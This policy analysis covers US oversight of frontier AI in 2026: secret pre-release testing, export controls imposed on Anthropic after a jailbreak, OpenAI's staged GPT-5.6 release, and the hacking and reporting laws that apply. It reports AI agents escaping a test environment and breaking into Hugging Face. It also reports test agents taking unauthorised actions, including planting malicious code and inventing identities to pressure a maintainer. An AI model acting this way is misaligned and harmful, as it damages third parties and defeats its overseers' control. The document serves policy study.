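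An interagency group called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, carries out the tests under CAISI's supervision. It draws staff from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to the article *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the group has not disclosed its benchmarks. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models, and in May it published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine widely used public benchmarks, covering subjects from cybersecurity to mathematics.

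CAISI became less open in June. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The center could still test models internally and share results with other agencies. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish where possible. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he argued that open findings helped outside researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

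The pause was only partial, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July. But Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had directed the center, in its own 2025 AI plan, to study this subject and publish the results where appropriate. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Without the center's assessments, the public has to rely more on what developers choose to reveal about their models.

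CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Collin Burns, an AI researcher formerly at Anthropic, lost the director's post in April after four days. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The center still had no permanent leader in November. That month, ABC News called it "tiny" and reported that its staff were answering to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence.

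The order relies on existing appropriations and provides no new money for this work, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can reorganise the center or change its duties without congressional approval.

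### The case for a secret and voluntary scheme

Cairncross has made the administration's main argument for a voluntary scheme, which is that regulation would be too slow. In August he said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it had gone through the necessary process. He preferred a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly to problems. On 1 October he again warned against overregulation and called for closer collaboration with industry to counter China, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026).

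Some evidence supports this. The agencies designed the framework in under 60 days, while Congress has not passed a comparable law. Companies that take part also benefit because they can work more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security. A voluntary scheme can't compel a reluctant company, but the largest developers were already cooperating.

In August, officials gave no clear reason for the secrecy, but in October they gave several in a letter to Protect Democracy. They wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. They also claimed protection for legal advice and internal deliberations.

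Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and so escape designation, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials fear most. Even the partners' names may need protection, since an organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model is an attractive target for thieves.

### The critics' case

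Many critics accept these points but object that the rules are secret. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, calls pre-release review reasonable in principle. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asks what makes a model covered by the rules, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what officials will tell the public. By early August, roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, but nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen those organisations.

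De Mooy's best evidence comes from export controls, where the government has for decades published the technical limits above which encryption software or computer hardware needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI models by publishing the types of hacking ability that lead to a review. De Mooy also proposes that a review end in release unless officials can name a legal power to hold the model back and explain why they are using it.

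A public threshold is harder to set for hacking ability than for computer chips, because a developer can't measure a model's abilities before training it. President Biden's order instead set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. Developers can calculate this number in advance, but more efficient training can keep a capable model below the threshold, and further training after the main run can add dangerous skills with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore suggests using a public threshold as a first screen, then running classified tests on the models that exceed it.

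Others worry more about how officials might use their discretion. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported any such favouritism, but outsiders could not detect it under the present rules. Large companies may benefit even if officials act fairly, because small companies cannot prepare for rules they have never read. Only developers had a formal part in designing the framework, and Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the August preview largely left out open-source developers.

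Some critics want less government involvement and others want more. The James Madison Institute said that CAISI's existing agreements were enough, and that any administration would eventually turn a regulatory "choke point" into a political tool. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models* reported Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans. The Congressional Research Service identified three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

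The administration has a good case for keeping its tests secret, but a weak one for withholding all seven pages of the framework. An attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, what makes an organisation eligible for early access or whether a developer can appeal. Developers need those facts to plan, and Congress needs them to judge whether the scheme works.

### Models that developers do not plan to release

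Even if the White House published everything, the order would still have a more basic limitation, because it sets no time for testing models that developers keep for their own use. Section 3 lets developers ask about models "under development", but it ties the government's access to a planned release, and a model kept for internal use has no release date from which to count back 30 days. The company can still offer such a model for testing. The secret framework may go further, though its title mentions only covered models.

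One of the two models involved in the breach of Hugging Face was an internal model that OpenAI was still testing. The order's timetable might not yet have applied to it, and might never have applied if OpenAI had not planned to release it.

The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raises a different problem. A review before release can show officials how well a model hacks, but not whether the developer can contain it during its own experiments. The government had worked closely with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, which was delayed at officials' request. The intrusion began two days later. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards against hacking for its test, and its isolated environment failed to contain the model. Testing internal models earlier would not solve this problem unless officials also examined the developer's test environments.

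AI agents have also taken unauthorised actions during government tests. The UK AI Security Institute's August disclosure covered more than Claude Mythos 5. According to Nextgov, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, then invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

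## Export controls and requests used to hold back models

Executive Order 14409 let developers decide when to release their models. But within four weeks of its signing, the Trump administration had held back the most capable models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, through an export-control letter to Anthropic and an informal request to OpenAI.

### Amazon's finding and the letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that look for flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the public. Uren (2026) explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that Fable 5's safeguards passed prompts about cybersecurity, chemistry or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Bypassing these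 safeguards with a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, would have given the public the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours without finding one.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak of some kind and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its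 own initiative. A Politico source cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or give any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

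Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom it could in theory have kept serving.

Amazon's finding may have triggered the controls without being the only reason for them, since officials had been uneasy about Anthropic for some time. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off the company's access soon after the government asked.

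### What the jailbreak exposed

Anthropic and the administration describe Amazon's discovery very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller. Amazon's prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

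Anthropic's account is easier to check because the company names the models it compared. But Anthropic also had the most to gain from the problem being judged minor, and in its first statement, on 12 June, it mentioned only known, minor vulnerabilities, not exploit code. Anthropic also says that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, the department's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate.

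Nobody had an agreed way to settle such a disagreement. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting a method that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

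Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first point according to Anthropic's tests, but high on the first two if the account in Fox Business is right.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Ten days later Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, but the letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list at any time.

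The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic also had to make promises. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported the terms of the lifting letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed them. Anthropic had agreed to:

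- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- inform the government of any malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

These terms cover models Anthropic had not yet built. The company publicly went further, promising to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic presented much of this as an extension of work it already did. But it could lose the right to sell its best models if it breaks the commitments in Lutnick's letter, a risk it would not face for leaving a voluntary agreement.

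### How a private letter can require a licence

The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, usually publishes rules that apply to everyone. It can also privately notify one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China.

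If an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. Sharing such technology with a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office could therefore count as an export to Canada. This rule is why the June letter applied to Anthropic's own staff.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

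### The legal objections

Lawyers disagree about whether these powers cover an AI model. Regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The department had earlier written a rule on model weights, which it later stopped enforcing. But Mayer Brown says the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology.

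Anthropic's customers also never receive the weights, only answers to their prompts. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now. The department could try to avoid this problem by treating each answer as the export, since the user does receive the answer. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter targeted the models, not particular outputs.

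The letter's geographic scope is another problem. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supports a concern about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation on military intelligence names specific countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered part of this at a House hearing in July.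 He testified that the department's letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

The free speech objection is less developed. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech in some cases, so Herrera and Nolan question whether the order could survive a First Amendment challenge. But a model's answers are not obviously its developer's speech, and few people would call a working exploit an expression of opinion. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never meant for publicly available AI systems. Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

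Anthropic complied without suing, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's central claim that the government exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. The act makes such claims harder by exempting export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff must instead show that officials acted outside their statutory powers or broke the Constitution. The department withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued.

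A firmer option, suggested by Mayer Brown, would be for the department to publish the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in a temporary control category for new technologies. All developers could then read the same rule.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the Anthropic dispute was over, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

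OpenAI agreed, and said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and officials gave feedback. When OpenAI tested whether Sol, the strongest version, could attack the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below the highest risk level in its safety policy. Altman made clear that the company did not like the arrangement, and OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

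CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told the news site Axios that the government had given OpenAI the green light for a wide release (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI nevertheless said it had received a green light. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026).

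### The argument that this is licensing

Critics began calling the arrangement a licensing regime within days of the June letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. De facto licensing means a practice in which developers wait for official approval although no law requires it. The argument has four premises:

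1. The government can force a model off the market at short notice.
2. It could do the same to any developer with a similar model.
3. Developers know this.
4. Developers therefore wait for approval before they release such models.

The events of June showed that the government can force a developer to withdraw a model, whether or not a court would eventually have upheld the letter. Anthropic's Fable 5 was out of general access for 18 days. A developer that expected to win in court might still cooperate rather than lose its best product for weeks.

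The government's legal theory also extends well beyond Anthropic. Mayer Brown notes that if remote access to a model is an export, the department could require licences for other AI models and many cloud products. In practice, officials have applied the theory more narrowly. One told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release, but the public cannot see where that level is set.

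Officials have made sure developers understand the threat. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores the voluntary process in the June order.

It is harder to show that developers wait because of the threat. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until officials were satisfied, which fits the argument. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI might have agreed to a limited preview anyway, to stay on good terms with officials or because it shared some of their concerns. Still, it said it did not prefer the arrangement, and its main rival's models were offline by government order in the same fortnight.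 The threat probably mattered, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that since Mythos the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. Many critics object mainly to the informality. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Transformer wrote that government oversight of truly dangerous models was probably necessary, but called this version arbitrary.

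### The administration's replies

Officials blame Anthropic for the severity of their response. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it issued the controls reluctantly after he refused. Uren, who also criticises the White House, agrees that Anthropic brushed off a concern it should have taken seriously. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say officials gave no details in the first call and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

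If Sacks is right, Anthropic could have avoided the controls. But his account also supports the licensing argument, because in it officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model and used export law when it would not. The order appears to have restricted foreign access mainly as a legal way to get the model withdrawn.

The need for speed is a better defence. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. Customers would lose some weeks of access if the suspension turned out to be a mistake, but waiting could let attackers into banks or hospitals.

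This reasoning justifies the first few days of the suspension better than the 18 that followed. Anthropic says it could reproduce the flagged behaviour on models that stayed on the market, so the suspension may have prevented little. It also hurt defenders, who lost the same tools. The wish to fix the jailbreak doesn't explain everything officials said, either. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which no change to Fable 5's safeguards could achieve. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials reached for blunt tools because they had neither a standard process for evaluating models nor proportionate remedies. They might, for example, have ordered Anthropic to block the technique within a few days while Fable 5 stayed online.

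The White House formally answers that the June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but that disclaimer does not limit the export law that the Commerce Department used. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls the directive the very preclearance regime that the order disclaimed. Kessler also weakened the White House's answer when he testified that export controls were the consequence of not following the order's voluntary path.

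### Releases after GPT-5.6

The government kept approving early users after the finished framework replaced the improvised arrangements of June. The last of the messages clearing trusted partners, which it withheld from Protect Democracy, is dated 17 September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6's general release.

That does not prove that developers also waited for permission to release models to the public. A single model can account for many messages because partners join in batches. In October, Adam Conner still described a de facto licensing system, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models the framework covered. Further export-control letters would also be hard to detect because they are private. The June letter became known because Anthropic had to tell its customers why two models had disappeared.

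### How the information reached the government

The federal government's strongest action against a developer that year began with a test result. No attacker is publicly known to have harmed anyone with Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Later that summer, models broke into real companies' systems, but none of those incidents led to an equally severe federal response.

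How officials learned of the problem helps to explain the difference. In most of the summer's incidents, the developer held the records and chose when to disclose the incident. Amazon had its own evidence and access to the cabinet, so Anthropic could not control when officials learned of the problem or how it was first described to them. Lutnick sent his letter one day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The decision may have rested on that evaluation and still been prompted by the conversation, since officials could already have had doubts about Mythos and needed only an occasion to act.

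Outside testers are valuable because they have less reason than a developer to play down a flaw. But a chief executive's phone calls are a poor way to choose which flaws the government hears about. Jassy said he was worried about all the frontier models, yet only Anthropic's came under export controls. A university researcher with the same finding would probably not have reached the Treasury secretary in a day.

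Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could also make developers less willing to be transparent with the government about their models. Companies that test a partner's model may hesitate to report problems too. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that Amazon had "snitched" on Anthropic.

In its letter lifting the controls, the Commerce Department tried to get information directly. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity was much like a reporting duty, but it bound only one company and came from a private negotiation. "Malicious activity" most naturally means people misusing a model, so it may not cover a model that breaks into a system by mistake or on its own initiative. Anthropic found this kind of break-in in its own test records less than four weeks later.

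## Other federal powers that reach AI developers

When the break-ins became public in July, federal officials had tools beyond voluntary testing and export controls. Prosecutors can charge people with computer intrusion, regulators can punish misleading statements, and the Pentagon can stop buying a company's products. But Congress wrote most of the laws behind these powers before frontier models existed, and it wrote the computer intrusion law with human intruders in mind.

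### Computer crime law and the problem of intent

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The act applies in the same way whether or not a developer has released the model involved. Executive Order 14409 directed the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the act, along with the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order created no new criminal authority.

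The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems used compromised credentials and took information. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the act would probably prohibit the same conduct by a human. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target, and the act requires intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, set out the offences a prosecutor might consider, including:

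- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information
- knowingly sending code that intentionally causes damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result

The lawyers consider the recklessness offence the most promising. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and set its models to exploit software flaws. The test environment's only outside connection was through a third party's proxy software. On 9 July, the models found a flaw in that software that let them reach the internet. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by running such a test with any outside connection.

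But this offence still requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove this requirement. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. Morris had meant the program to enter other people's machines, even if he had not meant to damage them. In a 2021 case a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that allegedly caused unintended damage, but Porsche had sent the update to the cars deliberately. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to keep its models away from outside computers.

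A developer's criminal liability could depend on what it knew. Most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, according to Just Security. A company would have a much weaker defence if it knew its agents were entering outsiders' systems and kept running the same test. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, after several warning signs, but knowing that agents have escaped some limits is different from knowing that they will break into another company. A prosecutor would also have to show who knew what, since the leaders with authority to stop the tests reportedly did not understand the warnings.

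In early August, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. But courts have considered AI agents under the act in another setting. In March 2026 a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon customers shop (Wu, 2026). On 5 August, apparently in the same dispute, an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed on a claim, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Perplexity's agent was doing what its users wanted, so the dispute offers little guidance on a model that acts without instructions.

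Victims can also sue for damages under the act, but they must first show a violation. A negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent, only that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's article points out that such breaches become easier to call foreseeable as they become more frequent. Each public disclosure may therefore weaken the next developer's defence. Voluntary federal guidance could have a similar effect. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns that the order's voluntary frameworks may become a standard of care.

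None of this requires a developer to disclose an intrusion, but it does give developers a reason to keep records. Cohen and colleagues advise that, before loosening a model's safeguards, developers document the risks, the containment measures and who approved the test, because a written risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness.

### The unfinished reporting rule for critical infrastructure

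The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to a federal duty to report such break-ins, but its reporting requirements have not taken effect. It will give covered organisations 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

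CISA proposed a rule to implement the act in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule that matched other federal reporting requirements. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA sent the final version, which is not public, to the White House budget office on 1 October. The office has often cleared such drafts within a few weeks, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, but this one was still pending on 10 November.

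The rule's final text will determine whether it covers AI developers. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) says the duties apply to a broad range of owners and operators in 16 critical sectors, and that the final rule could materially change their scope. Information technology is one of those sectors, so the rule might cover a large developer.

Even then, the act places the reporting duty on the organisation that experiences an incident. Hugging Face, if covered, would have had to report the July intrusion, but OpenAI would not have had to report it just because its agents were responsible. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed anything, so they would have had nothing to report.

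Under the rule, the government might learn more about incidents inside a developer's own systems. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. If the rule had been in force, had covered OpenAI and had treated the company's own agents as intruders, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. CISA could then have asked about the tests while there was still time to stop them. The act also lets CISA demand information from an organisation it believes has failed to report, and issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer.

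On 9 November, CISA announced an improved form for voluntary incident reports, with categories for incidents involving malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A break-in by an AI agent would probably count as hacking, but the categories would not distinguish it from an attack by a human.

### CISA's directives and its staff

CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies through binding operational directives. Executive Order 14409 required it to issue directives and other guidance by 2 July to speed up the defence of those agencies' systems. CISA also had to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

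These directives do not bind developers, but they can affect a company that sells to the government. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security used one to make agencies remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. A similar directive could require agencies to disconnect an AI product, but it couldn't make the developer stop using the model or explain a failed test. Federal News Network reported in September that an inspector general had found that government cyber directives "lack teeth", so agencies may not always comply promptly.

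CISA also has to do this work with far fewer people than it had in early 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that at least 998 employees, more than a third of the workforce, had resigned, lost their jobs or transferred by about January 2026. The acting director at the time, Madhu Gottumukkala, said "we have the staff that we need".

The agency has since changed course. His successor, Nick Andersen, announced in March that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). In June the homeland security secretary said that rebuilding would take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. By September about 250 prospective employees were awaiting clearance, according to the agency's chief (DiMolfetta, 2026). Those hires would replace only about a quarter of the people who left.

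However, CISA faces a planned budget cut of around $700 million and the expected loss of about 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'*. In October CISA published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services, which DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* as part of the agency's recovery from staff cuts. If the CIRCIA rule takes effect during this period, CISA will receive many more reports while it is still rebuilding the teams that have to read them.

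### The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws

A model that is good at hacking can also find flaws for defenders to repair. But if a hundred organisations scan the same software with these models, its maintainers may get a hundred reports of one flaw and miss a more dangerous one. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until 2 July to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to prevent this. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches to distribute first.

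Developers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and the order gives the clearinghouse no power to demand information from them. The clearinghouse also deals with flaws in software, not the behaviour of AI models. Suppose a model escapes from its test environment through an unknown flaw in a proxy program, as OpenAI's did. The developer could report the flaw so that other users of the program get a patch, without telling officials that a model had used it to escape.

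### What companies must tell investors and consumers

Securities law requires some disclosure, but its purpose is to protect investors. A company that offers shares to the public must describe its material risks and legal disputes in a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors can sue over a statement that is false or leaves out a required fact.

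The share-offering documents that Anthropic filed in 2026 had to meet this standard. The export controls that took its best models offline in June and the Pentagon dispute described below are likely candidates for disclosure because both affected sales. An incident during a test would have to be disclosed only if it was material, for example if it exposed the company to large lawsuits or made a statement about its safeguards misleading. A harmless escape could reveal a lot about a model and still be too minor to matter to investors.

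Companies already on the stock market must also follow a rule that the SEC adopted in 2023, which requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the data on them, so it may not apply to Google's parent company, Alphabet, when a Google model breaks into someone else's network. A company of Alphabet's size could also reasonably decide that three small break-ins did not matter to its investors.

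Consumer protection law covers a wider range of conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer that advertised secure test environments while knowing that models kept escaping from them might face a deception claim. Silence about an incident is harder to challenge, unless it makes the company's other statements misleading.

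The FTC can also order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, about companion chatbots. It could send developers similar orders about unreleased models and failed containment. But each order is a one-off inquiry, so officials must first know what to ask about.

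In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' photos. A similar settlement with a frontier developer could end the use of a model, though probably only after a long investigation.

### The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

For a time the federal government did require information about models that developers had not released. President Biden's 2023 order, White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the Defense Production Act, which helps the government secure goods and services for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies to provide, on an ongoing basis:

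- their current and planned training of powerful models, and how they protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
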